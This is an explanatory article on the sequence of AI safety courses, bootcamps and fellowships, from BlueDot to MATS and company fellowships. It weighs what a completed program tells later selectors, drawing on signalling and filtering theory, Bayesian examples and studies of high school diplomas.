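# Completed AI safety courses and fellowships as credentials for the next program

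## What are the steps from a first course to a job in AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, whether because systems act against their developers' intentions or because people misuse them. Many people who want a job in the field first go through several programs, which can be courses, bootcamps or fellowships. The usual order is an introductory online course, a bootcamp (a short, intensive program that teaches technical skills through exercises), a part-time research project under a mentor, a full-time paid fellowship, and then a job. Participants often think of these steps as a ladder.

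Some graduates of one program apply to the next, so finishing a program, or just getting into it, can count in an applicant's favour at later steps. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the steps are and who decided their order.

### The rungs in 2026

The usual first step is a course from BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic start-up that by its own count has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Its *AGI Strategy* course (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) takes 25 hours, over five days or five weeks. Participants read and write on their own, then meet about eight peers and a facilitator in two-hour video calls. The course is free, and those who complete it receive a digital certificate. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* has the same format but takes 30 hours, and covers the main research areas, such as interpretability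 (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluations. People have to apply to both courses, but BlueDot tells applicants to the strategy course, "We don't care about your CV". *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for newcomers, gives no acceptance rate for BlueDot and assumes that getting in is easy.

Bootcamps come next, and the two best known are ML4Good and the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA). ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day residential camps for about 20 people, with a technical track and a governance track. Tuition, lodging and meals are free, but participants mostly pay for their own travel. ARENA lasts four to five weeks. Its ninth round, from 5 October to 6 November 2026, has about 30 places at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for safety organisations. Participants build and train their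 own transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, then study reinforcement learning and model evaluation and finish with a one-week project. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, visas, housing and food. Its applicants fill in a form, take a coding assessment and have an interview.

Carolina Oliveira, then on ML4Good's staff, told the interviewer Gergő Gaspar that ARENA was "extremely technical" while ML4Good aimed at AI safety more generally. She said a typical round in 2025 drew 130 to 150 applications, from which ML4Good interviewed about 40 people and accepted about 20, an acceptance rate of 13 to 15 per cent. ML4Good had recently added the interview, which lasts about 15 minutes, because language models had made it easy to fake motivation on a written form.

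In the next step, people do research for the first time, usually unpaid and alongside a job or a degree. The largest program of this kind is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which matches each participant with a mentor's project. SPAR advertised more than 130 projects for its February to May 2026 round. The work is remote, and SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* sets the commitment at 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. AI Safety Camp is older and, according to the roadmap, somewhat more selective.

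SPAR applicants can apply to several projects, and mentors judge each application separately. In autumn 2025, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular five. SPAR accepted 13 per cent of people who applied to one or two projects that round and 20 per cent of those who applied to three to five. The roadmap's figure of about 20 per cent for SPAR is therefore the rate for the second group. One applicant's account, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), puts the overall rate for a cohort at around 18 per cent. The same applicant was first rejected from every project, apparently because of a misunderstanding, then heard from two mentors who had wanted to take them on, and got in after Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, looked into it.

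Full-time fellowships are a different proposition, since people generally have to leave a job or take time out of a degree. MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the most prominent. It is in person and paid, and applicants need two references. CAIAC's *Technical Resources*, a student group's listing, describes it as a ten-week program in Berkeley, and the roadmap puts its acceptance rate for summer 2026 at about 5 per cent. Others on this rung:

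- Astra lasts five months at the Berkeley research centre of the non-profit Constellation. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes it as fully funded, with research management and career support on top of a mentor. The latest round runs from September 2026 to February 2027.
- LASR Labs has its participants work full-time from LISA in London. A recent summer cohort ran from about July to October, according to *Programs Directory*, a third-party list.
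- Pivotal, also at LISA, ran for nine weeks from February to April 2026. The listing by Harvard FAS Career Services, *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*, gives a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, with meals and help towards travel, accommodation and computing costs.
- ERA brings students and early-career researchers to Cambridge in the summer, for eight weeks in CAIAC's listing, and covers governance as well as technical work.
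- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, runs the best-known fellowship for people who want to do policy research and not machine learning.

Two AI companies run their own fellowships. Anthropic's is a paid, full-time, four-month program with desks in London or Berkeley and remote options in the United States, Britain and Canada, according to the listing *AI Safety Fellow*. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for computing. In autumn 2025 it took 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications, which the roadmap converts to a rate of "at most 1.6%". That rate is based on participants rather than offers, so the acceptance rate was a little higher if some people turned down an offer. OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026.

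The final step is a research or engineering job at an AI company, a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a non-profit such as METR or Redwood Research. Constellation reports that over 80 per cent of the first cohort of its Astra fellowship now work full-time in AI safety. LASR Labs reports that 90 per cent of its alumni are in AI safety or security, and Anthropic says it hired over 35 per cent of its past fellows. These are the organisations' own figures, and none includes a comparison with similar people who did not take part.

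### How the rungs appeared

The sequence of programs developed piecemeal. AI Safety Camp is the oldest of the part-time fellowships. The introductory course started as a reading group, AGI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* announced a round for February to April 2023, with eight weeks of reading and online discussion and a four-week project, at about four hours a week. The team had run earlier rounds and had just adopted the name BlueDot Impact. The introductory course has since shrunk from three months to as little as five days.

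ML4Good began in 2022. Its founder had tried hackathons, online courses and talks to get people to commit to the field, and Oliveira told Gaspar that the bootcamp proved the most cost-effective. ARENA had completed eight rounds when it advertised its ninth. The AI companies' fellowships are among the newest programs, and OpenAI's is only months old. Introductory courses, technical bootcamps and mentored projects were all available before the companies added their own step near the end of the sequence.

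### Two published orderings

Someone who wants to know which program to try first will find more than one answer. The roadmap sorts programs into four levels, for people who want a full-time job as a technical researcher:

1. BlueDot's two courses, for an overview of the field.
2. Training in machine learning and research: ARENA above all, with ML4Good, three-day hackathons by the organisation Apart, and BlueDot's 30-hour Project Sprint.
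3. Part-time, unpaid, online fellowships such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp. The aim is a first strong research result, preferably a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, and the guide's author expects that most people will need several such fellowships in a row.
4. Full-time, paid, on-site fellowships, to which the author attributes acceptance rates of 3 to 10 per cent.

The author adds, on anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted at level 4 already has a first-author paper in the main program of a leading conference, or the equivalent. If that is right, the upper fellowships mostly admit people who can already do research, and people without a university laboratory would get that paper at level 3. The author advises machine-learning researchers with several publications to skip the lower levels and apply to the top fellowships or directly for jobs.

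The other ordering is a "readiness grid" from 2026, which grew out of a study of the rejection letters that programs send. Its author objected that the ladder has only one dimension. Someone rejected from a technical fellowship may need a lower rung, but may equally well belong in policy or operations. The grid therefore has three columns (technical research, policy and governance, and generalist work such as operations and communications) and four stages of readiness. Stage 0 covers hackathons, self-study, local groups and writing in public, which anyone can begin this week without applying. Stage 1 covers structured introductions with a low bar, stage 2 a first project under a mentor, and stage 3 competitive programs, which are usually full-time. The author filled in the cells with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model, and admitted that the result was "somewhat vibes based".

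The two schemes number their steps differently, so a difference of one between the columns below means little, and the important comparison is which programs share a step.

| Program | Level (1 to 4) | Stage (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Apart hackathons | 2 | 0 |
| BlueDot courses | 1 | 1 |
| ML4Good | 2 | 1 |
| ARENA | 2 | 2 |
| SPAR | 3 | 2 |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 | 2 |
| MATS, technical research | 4 | 3 |
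| Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships | 4 | 3 |

The roadmap and the grid agree on the beginning and end of the path but differ on the middle, most clearly on ARENA. In the roadmap, ARENA is preparation, where people learn the engineering that mentors will later expect, and it is placed beside ML4Good and below SPAR. In the grid, it is a stage above ML4Good and in the same cell as SPAR, although ARENA's participants spend most of their time on set exercises and only the last week on a project. BlueDot adds to the confusion by listing ARENA with MATS and Astra among the fellowships its alumni go on to.

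LASR Labs, ERA and Pivotal are also in that stage 2 cell. One commenter on the grid called it "wild" to put SPAR and AI Safety Camp in the same box as ERA, and proposed dividing programs into part-time unpaid ones, full-time paid competitive ones and a small elite. The commenter seems right. Working on a remote project for a few evening hours a week is very different from working full-time in Cambridge for two months, and a selector who treated the two as equal would ignore useful information. On the policy side, GovAI's fellowship is similarly hard to place. The grid lists it at stage 2, below the Horizon Institute's placements in Washington, but it is full-time and paid, which are the features that define the roadmap's top level. MATS appears in the grid twice, at stage 3 for technical research and at stage 2 for policy.

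The acceptance rates above don't settle the order. ML4Good, which is near the bottom in both schemes, accepted 13 to 15 per cent of its applicants, while SPAR accepted about 18 per cent. A rate depends on who applies as well as on the program's standards, and a program for beginners may reject many of the beginners who apply.

No body accredits these programs or decides which must come first. Both orderings were written by individuals from what they had seen, and readers argued with both. Under the roadmap, one reader objected to the entry for Algoverse, an organisation whose main research program charges students about $3,000 by that reader's estimate. Algoverse's founder replied that the fellowship on the list was a separate program, free to participants and funded by philanthropy, and the author kept it in. The order is a convention, and some organisers would like people to skip parts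 of it. Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good's board wanted people ready to contribute at once, without a string of fellowships in between.

### Prerequisites, expectations and advantages

Applicants may still have to follow a convention if selectors (the admissions teams, mentors or employers who decide on applications) act on it. An earlier program can matter in three distinct ways.

A formal prerequisite is a condition that applicants must meet to be considered at all. It is hard to find an organisation that requires applicants to have completed another organisation's program. ARENA asks for good Python, some mathematics and a sense of how the applicant might contribute to technical safety, but names no earlier program. MATS requires two references, which could come from a former mentor or a professor. Where prerequisites exist, they are between stages of one organisation's own sequence.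 Apart is the clearest case. People enter a hackathon, 5 to 20 per cent of submissions advance to a "Studio" of four to six weeks, and 40 per cent of Studio participants reach the fellowship, which works out to between 2 and 8 per cent of submissions. BlueDot likewise presents its Project Sprint as something to apply for after the technical course.

An informal expectation is weaker, because the selector names a program as the usual way to get a certain background but accepts substitutes. ML4Good asks that applicants "have taken a first step into AI Safety", and its examples include a BlueDot course, events with a university group, and wide reading. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative wanted applicants to a two-week bootcamp in 2025 to have basic familiarity with the subject, and OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* gives AI Safety Fundamentals as the example. BlueDot Impact calls its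 strategy course "not required, but strongly recommended" for people starting the technical one. Mentors' expectations about ARENA are also informal. According to the roadmap, many of them assume that a fellow knows the ARENA material, which anyone can study online without attending the program in London.

In all other cases, completing a program improves an applicant's chances, but nobody asks for it. The roadmap says the BlueDot certificate helps in this way because nearly every other program is more selective, but it doesn't estimate how much the certificate helps. Most steps from a first course to a job seem to be of this kind. Their advantages are the hardest to observe from outside, because an application form need not mention them.

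A credential is a record of admission to or completion of a program that a later selector treats as evidence about the applicant. Admission is enough, so someone whom Anthropic picked out of 2,000 applications has a credential before doing any work there. A paper written during a fellowship is not a credential in this sense, because a selector can read it and judge it directly, and the roadmap gives such output much more weight than a line on a CV. A certificate that no admissions team or employer takes into account is not a credential either. A person who works through ARENA's online material alone may know everything a mentor expects and still have no credential.

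## What can a completed program tell the next selector?

Suppose two people apply for the same fellowship, and both can build a transformer from scratch. One learned how at ARENA in London, and the other worked through the same exercises at home. A selector who prefers the ARENA graduate must be relying on something besides the skill, most likely the fact that ARENA's staff tested and interviewed that person and turned others away. Economists have studied for fifty years how much an employer can infer from a credential, though they had university degrees and high school diplomas in mind.

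### Four kinds of evidence in one line

A CV line such as "SPAR, spring 2026" can represent four things: a decision to admit the applicant, skills the applicant gained, work the project produced, and a mentor's opinion of the applicant. These often occur together, but a selector can check some far more easily than others.

A selector can easily see from a CV that an applicant was admitted to a program, but to use that information, the selector has to know who made the decision and on what grounds. At SPAR, individual mentors decide, and some projects draw far more applicants than others, so the same CV line can reflect very different amounts of competition. BlueDot's strategy course doesn't consider CVs, so admission to it is little evidence of past achievement.

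A completed program on a CV is weak evidence of skill, because people can attend a program and learn little, or learn a lot without attending. But the next selector can often test skill directly. Once two applicants have done equally well on a coding test, it hardly matters where they learned to code. Some skills, such as judging which research idea deserves three months of work, are hard to test in an hour, and for those a selector may have to rely on the CV.

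Selectors can inspect the work an applicant produced in a program, but a paper with five names on it doesn't show who had the idea and who fixed the plots. A selector with hundreds of applications will also probably not read every paper, and may just check whether a good conference accepted it. The selector is then again relying on someone else's admission decision, this time that of the conference's reviewers.

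A mentor has watched the applicant for weeks or months and knows things that don't appear in a paper, such as how the person reacts when an experiment fails. The mentor's letter tells a selector more if the selector knows the mentor's standards. If a mentor ranks someone among the best three of twenty people supervised, and the selector has seen how that mentor's earlier recommendations turned out, the letter may be more useful than everything else in the application. Warm praise from a mentor the selector doesn't know is much less useful. MATS applicants who have no professor to ask can get a reference through a part-time project. A course facilitator who met the applicant in a few video calls can say less about them.

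An applicant with a good paper and a well-known referee therefore gains little more from listing a completed program. The listing probably matters most in the first screening, when a selector has a few minutes per application and hasn't yet contacted referees.

### Human capital, signals and filters

Human capital theory, which the economist Gary Becker set out in a 1964 book, treats education as an investment. Students give up time and money to become more productive, and they earn more because they produce more. In Bet On It's *What Arrow Said About Education in 1973*, Bryan Caplan quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that for formal theory it doesn't matter how a student's productivity rises. Under human capital theory, an ARENA graduate and someone who learned the same things at home are equally good candidates.

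*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that education could raise wages even if it taught nothing. In Spence's model, an employer cannot see how productive applicants are and has to judge them by visible traits. Some of these traits are fixed, and Spence called them indices. He called the ones applicants can acquire at a cost, such as education, signals. The employer bases its offers on how earlier hires with the same traits turned out, and applicants decide how much education to get based on those offers. The employer then keeps or revises its beliefs after seeing how the next hires perform. The market is in equilibrium when the employer no longer has reason to revise them.

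Arrow published his own model the same year in "Higher Education as a Filter". In this model, the information comes from the college's decisions. *The Testing and Sorting Functions of Higher Education* (Burdett, 1976) summarises the model as two filters, one when college selects entrants and another when it passes or fails them. Arrow assumed in the model that college did nothing else, but Caplan's post also quotes Arrow's disclaimer that he did not believe this of real colleges. The filter is useful to employers only if the people who get through are more productive on average than those who don't, an assumption known as positive screening. *Let's assume that university is only a "filter"* (Gamel, 2000) concludes from the model that higher education has to work as a quota system and that society loses when universities issue too many degrees.

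With both signalling and filtering, an employer learns something about applicants from a degree even if the degree taught them nothing. But signalling depends on applicants knowing roughly how good they are and acting on it, while filtering also works on people who have no idea, including many newcomers to a research field.

The theories lead to different predictions in two unusual cases: a person who was admitted to a program but never finished it, and a person who finished a program that admits everyone.

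| Theory | Admitted, did not finish | Finished a program open to all |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Worth only what the person learned before leaving | Worth as much as a selective program that teaches the same things |
| Signalling | Worth something if getting in costs weak applicants more | Worth something if finishing costs weak participants so much more that they stay away |
| Filter | Worth something if the admissions team judges well | Worth something only if weak participants fail or drop out |

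Someone who wins a place on Anthropic's fellowship but turns it down for a job elsewhere has gained nothing on the human capital view. On the filter view, an employer should be nearly as impressed by them as by someone who went. A BlueDot certificate is close to the opposite case if the 2026 roadmap is right that getting in is easy. The certificate should still matter on the human capital view to the extent that the course teaches something, but it could work as a filter only through people dropping out.

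Whether a certificate like that is a signal depends on what the selector wants to know. Spence pointed out that how hard a trait is to acquire can depend on one ability and not on another, so the trait may be a signal for some jobs and useless for others. People with no real interest in AI safety would find 25 hours of reading and discussion tedious, and most wouldn't bother, so finishing is some evidence of interest. It's hard to see why it would be much evidence of research ability.

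Nothing forces a choice between the theories. A bootcamp can select well, teach well and put off the half-hearted, all in the same month.

### When a credential separates strong from weak applicants

Spence's central condition is that the credential must cost strong candidates less than weak ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fellowship place is worth 10 to anyone who gets it, and the fellowship takes everyone who has finished a certain bootcamp and nobody else. The bootcamp costs strong candidates 6 in time, lost income and effort, so they come out 4 ahead. It costs weak candidates 12, because they need much longer to prepare and struggle throughout, so they would end up 2 behind. Only the strong candidates do the bootcamp, so the fellowship is right to believe that bootcamp graduates are strong, even if they learned nothing there.

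If the costs fall to 2 and 3, perhaps because the organisers start paying for travel and drop the hardest exercises, strong candidates gain 8, weak ones gain 7, and everyone does the bootcamp. Having it on a CV then no longer distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones, but lacking it still counts against an applicant, since selectors may assume that only a weak candidate would skip something so easy. They could be wrong about that and never find out, because nobody skips it.

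The bootcamp still takes less effort for strong candidates in the second case, but it separates them from weak ones only if the value of a place lies between the two levels of effort. That value also depends on how many places there are. Suppose the strong graduates alone outnumbered the places by four to one, and the fellowship chose among graduates by lot. Completing the bootcamp would then give a one-in-four chance of something worth 10, or 2.5 on average. That is more than the effort of 2 it takes strong candidates and less than the 3 it takes weak ones, so only strong candidates would enroll and even the easy bootcamp would separate the two groups again.

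In Spence's example, workers produce either 1 or 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly, so the model doesn't determine which one the market will end up with. The more productive workers spend 0.55 on education at a threshold of 1.1 and 0.95 at a threshold of 1.9. The employer learns the same thing in both cases, so the extra 0.4 is wasted.

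Signalling can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are of each kind, then without signalling the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive half get 1, and the other half keep at most about 1.45 after paying for their education. The more productive workers can gain only when they are a minority, because the average wage they would otherwise get is then low. Spence accepted the objection that his example leaves out the value of putting the right people in the right jobs. In AI safety that value could be large, since good mentors are scarce and can supervise only a few people at a time.

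Spence's paper also has a counterpart to the case where everyone takes the bootcamp. If employers believe that anyone whose education is below a threshold is certain to be unproductive, and the threshold is low enough (below 0.5 when the low- and high-productivity groups are the same size), all workers get the education and employers learn nothing from it. Spence calls such requirements "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". He also showed that two groups with the same abilities can face different thresholds, say 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, just because employers look at each group's record separately. By the same reasoning, selectors could come to expect two programs from applicants without a well-known university behind them and none from the rest, even if no one has checked whether the extra programs are informative.

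How hard a program is to complete depends only partly on ability. Without a stipend, a month at ARENA is much easier for a student on holiday than for a parent with a job, however able either of them is. These differences make completion a weaker signal of ability, and a selector who ignores them will mistake a lack of savings for a lack of talent. Applying can also become easier without any program intending it. Language models reduced the effort most for unmotivated applicants, and ML4Good's interview can be seen as an attempt to restore the difference in effort between them and motivated applicants.

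### How much one admission decision reveals

In the signalling example, selectors end up knowing everything or nothing. Real admissions teams make mistakes, and we can use Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) to work out how much the next selector can learn from their decisions. In another invented example, 100 of a program's 1,000 applicants are strong, and the program admits 30 per cent of the strong applicants and 5 per cent of the rest.

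| | Strong | Not strong | Total | Share strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Admitted | 30 | 45 | 75 | 40% |
| Rejected | 70 | 855 | 925 | 7.6% |

A selector who knows only that someone was admitted should raise the estimated chance that the person is strong from 10 to 40 per cent, although most of the people admitted are still not strong. Rejection is hardly evidence at all. It lowers the chance only from 10 to 7.6 per cent, because the program turns away most strong applicants too. A selector who considers only people with the credential therefore excludes 70 of the 100 strong applicants without reading their work.

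The result depends on the ratio between the two admission rates, here 30 to 5, or six to one, and on the share of strong people among applicants. The acceptance rate, which people usually quote, measures neither. It is 7.5 per cent in the example, but a lottery with 75 winners would have the same rate, and winning it would be no evidence of strength. If the same admissions team had 300 strong applicants out of 1,000, it would admit 90 of them and 35 others. The program would look less selective, with an acceptance rate of 12.5 per cent, but the share of strong entrants would rise from 40 to 72 per cent.

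Suppose that the 75 entrants all apply to a second program, which also admits 30 per cent of strong applicants and 5 per cent of the rest. If its mistakes are independent of the first program's, it admits on average 9 of the 30 strong applicants and 2.25 of the 45 others, so 80 per cent of its entrants are strong. Independence means that, among equally strong people, those admitted to the first program are no more likely than others to be admitted to the second. Two programs might come close to independence if they test different things, such as coding under time pressure and the quality of a research proposal.

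If the second program instead admits anyone the first one admitted, the share stays at 40 per cent, and the second line on the applicant's CV gives a selector no new evidence. Even partial copying makes the second credential much less informative. If the second program admits a random half of the 75 without assessing them and assesses the other half on its own, it admits about 20 strong people and 24 others. The share of strong entrants is then 45 per cent, much closer to 40 than to 80. A selector who sees both names on a CV and treats them as two separate judgements will be badly overconfident about that person.

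Independence also has a drawback. Only 9 of the original 100 strong applicants hold both credentials, so an employer who required both would have a very good pool but exclude the other 91, some of whom would have got in on another attempt.

Completion can be treated as one more filter after admission. Suppose 40 per cent of the people admitted are strong. If 95 per cent of the strong and 90 per cent of the others finish, about 41 per cent of those who finish are strong. If 90 per cent of the strong and 60 per cent of the others finish, the share is 50 per cent. So when nearly everyone completes a program, the next selector learns little more from completion than from admission, and any further value must come from what people learned, what they made, or what a mentor can report about them.

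### Tests from schools and ordinary jobs

Researchers have tried to separate signal from skill by looking at diplomas. Earnings often jump when people finish a degree, by more than the last year of study seems to justify. Economists call this the sheepskin effect, after the material of old diplomas. The jump might reflect skill, if an incomplete education is of little use, like a car with three tyres. But Caplan writes in Bet On It's *Martorell and Clark's "The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma"* that most researchers take it as evidence of signalling. Neither reading accounts for differences between people who finish and people who don't that are missing from the data.

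*The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Martorell and Clark, 2010) tries to separate the effect of a diploma from the effects of schooling and ability. Florida and Texas required students to pass an exit exam to get a diploma. Students who just passed and students who just failed had much the same schooling and were about equally able, so luck on the day largely decided which of them passed. An employer would see the diploma but not the exam score. Any difference in later earnings between the two groups should therefore come from the diploma itself, which the version published under the same title (Clark and Martorell, 2014) calls "essentially a piece of paper".

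They found little sign that a diploma raised earnings. They could rule out an effect of 8 per cent in each state, and anything above 5 or 6 per cent with the states combined. That upper limit is below both the raw earnings gap between people with and without diplomas and the estimates from earlier studies that adjusted for differences between the groups. They could not rule out a premium of 3 or 4 per cent, which would be worth having over a working life.

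Passing an exit exam can change what people do next. *On the Threshold*, a 2022 study of such exams, found that barely passing raised the chance of completing a four-year degree by 2.1 percentage points among higher-income students. Only 13 per cent of those students near the cut-off completed one. A comparison around a pass mark may therefore include the effect of some extra education as well as that of the diploma. This could lower earnings for a few years while people are still studying, but in the long run it should raise the estimated value of a diploma, which makes the small estimates from Florida and Texas more striking.

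Employers may give a diploma so little weight because they soon find out how good their workers are. *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (Altonji and Pierret, 2001) tested whether they do, using 21,058 wage observations on 2,976 men from a long-running American survey. Many of the men had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test in their youth, and researchers could see their scores but employers generally could not. If employers first judge young workers by education and then learn from their performance, wages should become less closely tied to education and more closely tied to the test scores as workers gain experience.

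Among men with the same schooling, a higher test score brought essentially no extra pay when they entered the labour market. After ten years, a score one standard deviation higher went with wages about 7 per cent higher. Over the same ten years, the return to an extra year of education fell from about 9 to about 6 per cent. The rise for test scores is statistically significant, but the fall for education is only borderline. Altonji and Pierret also found the pattern when they used siblings' wages as the sign of ability that employers couldn't see, but it was too weak to be sure of when they used the father's education.

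Employers give more training to able and educated workers, which could explain why test scores mattered more over time but would not easily explain why education mattered less. Altonji and Pierret acknowledged that the model rests on some strong assumptions, above all that every employer knows whatever any employer has learned about a worker.

### From diplomas to eight-day bootcamps

These studies are about qualifications that take years to earn, whereas AI safety programs last days or months. The small effect of a high school diploma is weak evidence about the value of a fellowship place. Most Americans finish high school, so a diploma doesn't distinguish its holder much, while the top fellowships reject more than nine in ten applicants. However, a state sets the standard for its diploma, and every employer in the state has met people who hold one. AI safety programs have no common standard,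 so a selector who doesn't know how a program admits people can't tell whether its entrants resemble the 40 per cent in the example above or the winners of a lottery.

The exit-exam comparison would also be difficult to repeat with these programs. It compared students who had already had the same schooling, whereas an admissions cut-off determines who takes the program at all. A difference in later careers between applicants on either side of the cut-off could therefore come from the teaching, the mentor, the friends they made or the line on the CV. Such a comparison could help show whether a program changes outcomes, but not how much of the change is due to the credential.

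The idea that employers learn slowly about workers' ability applies best to this field. If employers take years to find out what a test could have shown at the start, then a mentor who has supervised someone's research full-time for three months knows something valuable that the next selector doesn't. But the assumption that all employers share what they know fits this field badly. A mentor's opinion reaches other organisations through references and private conversation, and selectors who don't hear it have to rely on the CV.

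Both studies measured pay, but a program's admissions team has to decide yes or no, and a little information can matter a great deal for that kind of decision. Suppose a fellowship interviews only applicants with at least a 20 per cent chance of being strong. With the numbers in the Bayes example, it would interview everyone with the credential and nobody without it, even though 70 of the 100 strong applicants lack the credential. An employer who adjusted wages using the same evidence would pay some people a bit less for a while and could correct the mistake later. Altonji and Pierret studied the wages of employed people and set aside discrimination in hiring, so their finding that employers correct their first impressions does not cover applicants who never got an interview.

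Spence restricted his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build up a reputation, and said it would fit other markets less well. People who want to work in AI safety, by contrast, may apply to the same few organisations several years running, and some selectors will remember them. Newcomers ought therefore to depend on credentials more than applicants who are already known. Programs are slow to learn how well a credential predicts performance. With 20 or 30 people in a cohort, a program needs several rounds to find out whether ARENA graduates, for instance, do better than the others it admits, and it can't find out if it stops admitting the others.

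## How much do programs count earlier programs when they admit people?

The application form for the summer 2026 round of MATS asked what kinds of AI safety course, research program and other activity applicants had already taken part in. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS's unsigned analysis of the answers, found that the number of kinds made almost no difference to whether a mentor wanted an applicant. This is the most direct evidence on how programs treat earlier programs, but it covers one round of one fellowship, and a fault in the form spoiled most of the answers about which programs people had done. For other programs, the evidence is mostly what the programs tell applicants, what reviewers and applicants report, and rejection letters.

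### What programs ask for

MATS advises people who want a stronger profile to join a research program such as SPAR or PIBBSS (a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines) and to build technical skills at ARENA or ML4Good. It also suggests self-directed research, or a master's degree or PhD in AI safety. Mentors want to see that an applicant learns quickly and does good research, and MATS accepts publications, blog posts and open-source projects as evidence. In a separate description of the fellowship, MATS says that there is no single "MATS profile" and that it welcomes people whom traditional pipelines may overlook.

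Anthropic was more open to newcomers when it announced its fellowship in 2024. It called earlier exposure to safety research valuable but said it was "just as interested" in people new to the field who had exceptional technical ability and a genuine commitment to safe AI. An introductory course might help such a person show commitment but would do little to show exceptional technical ability.

SPAR mentors often want very specific expertise for their projects. *Advice for applying*, from SPAR's spring 2026 round, warns that brilliant applicants may miss out because their skills don't match, and suggests searching the project descriptions for words such as "PyTorch" (a programming library for machine learning) or "law". A lawyer who has never done an AI safety program may therefore suit one project better than an ARENA graduate would.

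BlueDot aims its Project Sprint at graduates of its technical course, but according to BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, anyone can follow the sprint's guide on their own. Admitted applicants also receive mentoring and quick feedback. The main requirement is being able to finish a simple coding project without help.

In a round before mid-2024, BlueDot Impact also traced 92 per cent of rejections from its AI governance course to four mistakes. The most common was a vague account of how the applicant would use the course to have an impact (37 per cent), followed by misunderstanding what the course was about (32 per cent), an overly complicated plan (17 per cent) and contradictory goals (6 per cent). Lacking a credential was not among them, as one would expect of a course for beginners.

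Surprisingly for a competitive full-time fellowship, ERA put minimal weight on CVs in an early round, when it also covered climate change and nuclear war. It accepted 31 people from 631 applications. It scored written answers to open-ended questions, interviewed 80 people for about half an hour each, and weighted the written application and the interview five to three. The interviews changed the order of candidates considerably. Completing an earlier program could have helped an applicant answer the questions, but listing it on a CV can't have counted for much.

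Earlier programs can also help applicants because former mentors can write the references that some upper fellowships ask for. In 2025, the applicant yeedrag reported that MATS, Astra and ERA each asked for two references, while SPAR and LASR Labs asked for none.

### What reviewers and applicants report

The Lateral Workshop is a three-day program for experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety, and its first round drew more than 700 applications. Jacob, who reviewed them, wrote that the workshop interviewed nearly everyone who could clearly explain the field's priorities. Most of the people it rejected had not absorbed those priorities. Jacob thought people learn them by reading a variety of sources, which needn't take very long, and suggested podcasts, forum posts and published scenarios of how AI might develop. A BlueDot course could also teach them, but the reviewers were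 looking for understanding rather than a completed course, and they could judge that from a written answer.

They also wanted what Jacob called "costly signals of commitment", such as running a reading group on Saturdays or taking time off work to study. People can do either without being admitted to a program. In Spence's terms, unpaid leave may be a better signal of motivation than a free course, since it costs more and someone with only a passing interest is unlikely to take it. However, Jacob was reviewing people with established careers, and those who had shown clear competence at work stood out. Students have no such record, so reviewers of their applications may have more reason to look at earlier programs.

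One applicant to the autumn 2026 round of MATS got a place with OpenAI's safety team despite having no machine-learning or AI safety experience on their résumé. The applicant had written a preprint on automated planning and two mathematics papers, one with a well-known co-author, and was an intern at a large technology company. They applied to nine MATS streams, each a mentor or team that picks its own fellows, and eight turned them down, as did Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship. After the interview, the applicant thought that an essay had earned them the interview. It proposed a research project in detail, including which models to test and how early results would change the plan.

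So an earlier AI safety program is not necessary, even for a sought-after place. But this applicant did have other credentials, since the papers and the internship had also required selection by other people. Another applicant, who reached the MATS interviews after failing in previous rounds, concluded that AI safety research experience mattered "a fair bit", especially when it was close to the mentor's interests.

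yeedrag's results don't follow the order of the ladder. SPAR, Astra and ERA made offers, while MATS said no and so did MARS, a mostly online, unpaid program much like SPAR. yeedrag believed that ERA made offers to only about 1 per cent of applicants. If each program had mainly checked for the one below it, MARS should have been easier to get into than ERA or Astra. Fit with particular mentors and projects seems to matter more, along with luck.

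The programs also tested skill directly. Astra gave yeedrag five hours to form hypotheses about a research topic, run experiments and prepare a presentation. LASR Labs set a difficult test of machine-learning fundamentals. ERA used a recorded interview and then an hour of abstract questions from a researcher. yeedrag doesn't report whether SPAR on the résumé helped with the later applications. The two referees were an internship manager and a university professor, so neither came from an AI safety program.

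These accounts come from people who got in somewhere and chose to write about it. Someone who completed three programs and then gave up is less likely to publish a guide, so the accounts can show that a route exists but not how often it works.

### What happened to MATS applicants

The analysis of the MATS form comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short studies of MATS admissions dated 10 May. The studies are unsigned, are not on MATS's website, and read like internal notes written with a language model's help. In a few places the text doesn't match the tables. The studies are still much more informative than anything other programs have published.

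MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time in summer 2026. A language model screened out people who were clearly below the bar and graded the rest against a set of criteria. The highest-graded applicants then applied to individual streams, and each stream ranked its preferred applicants. According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, 2,203 people applied, at least one stream ranked 189 of them, and MATS made 126 offers.

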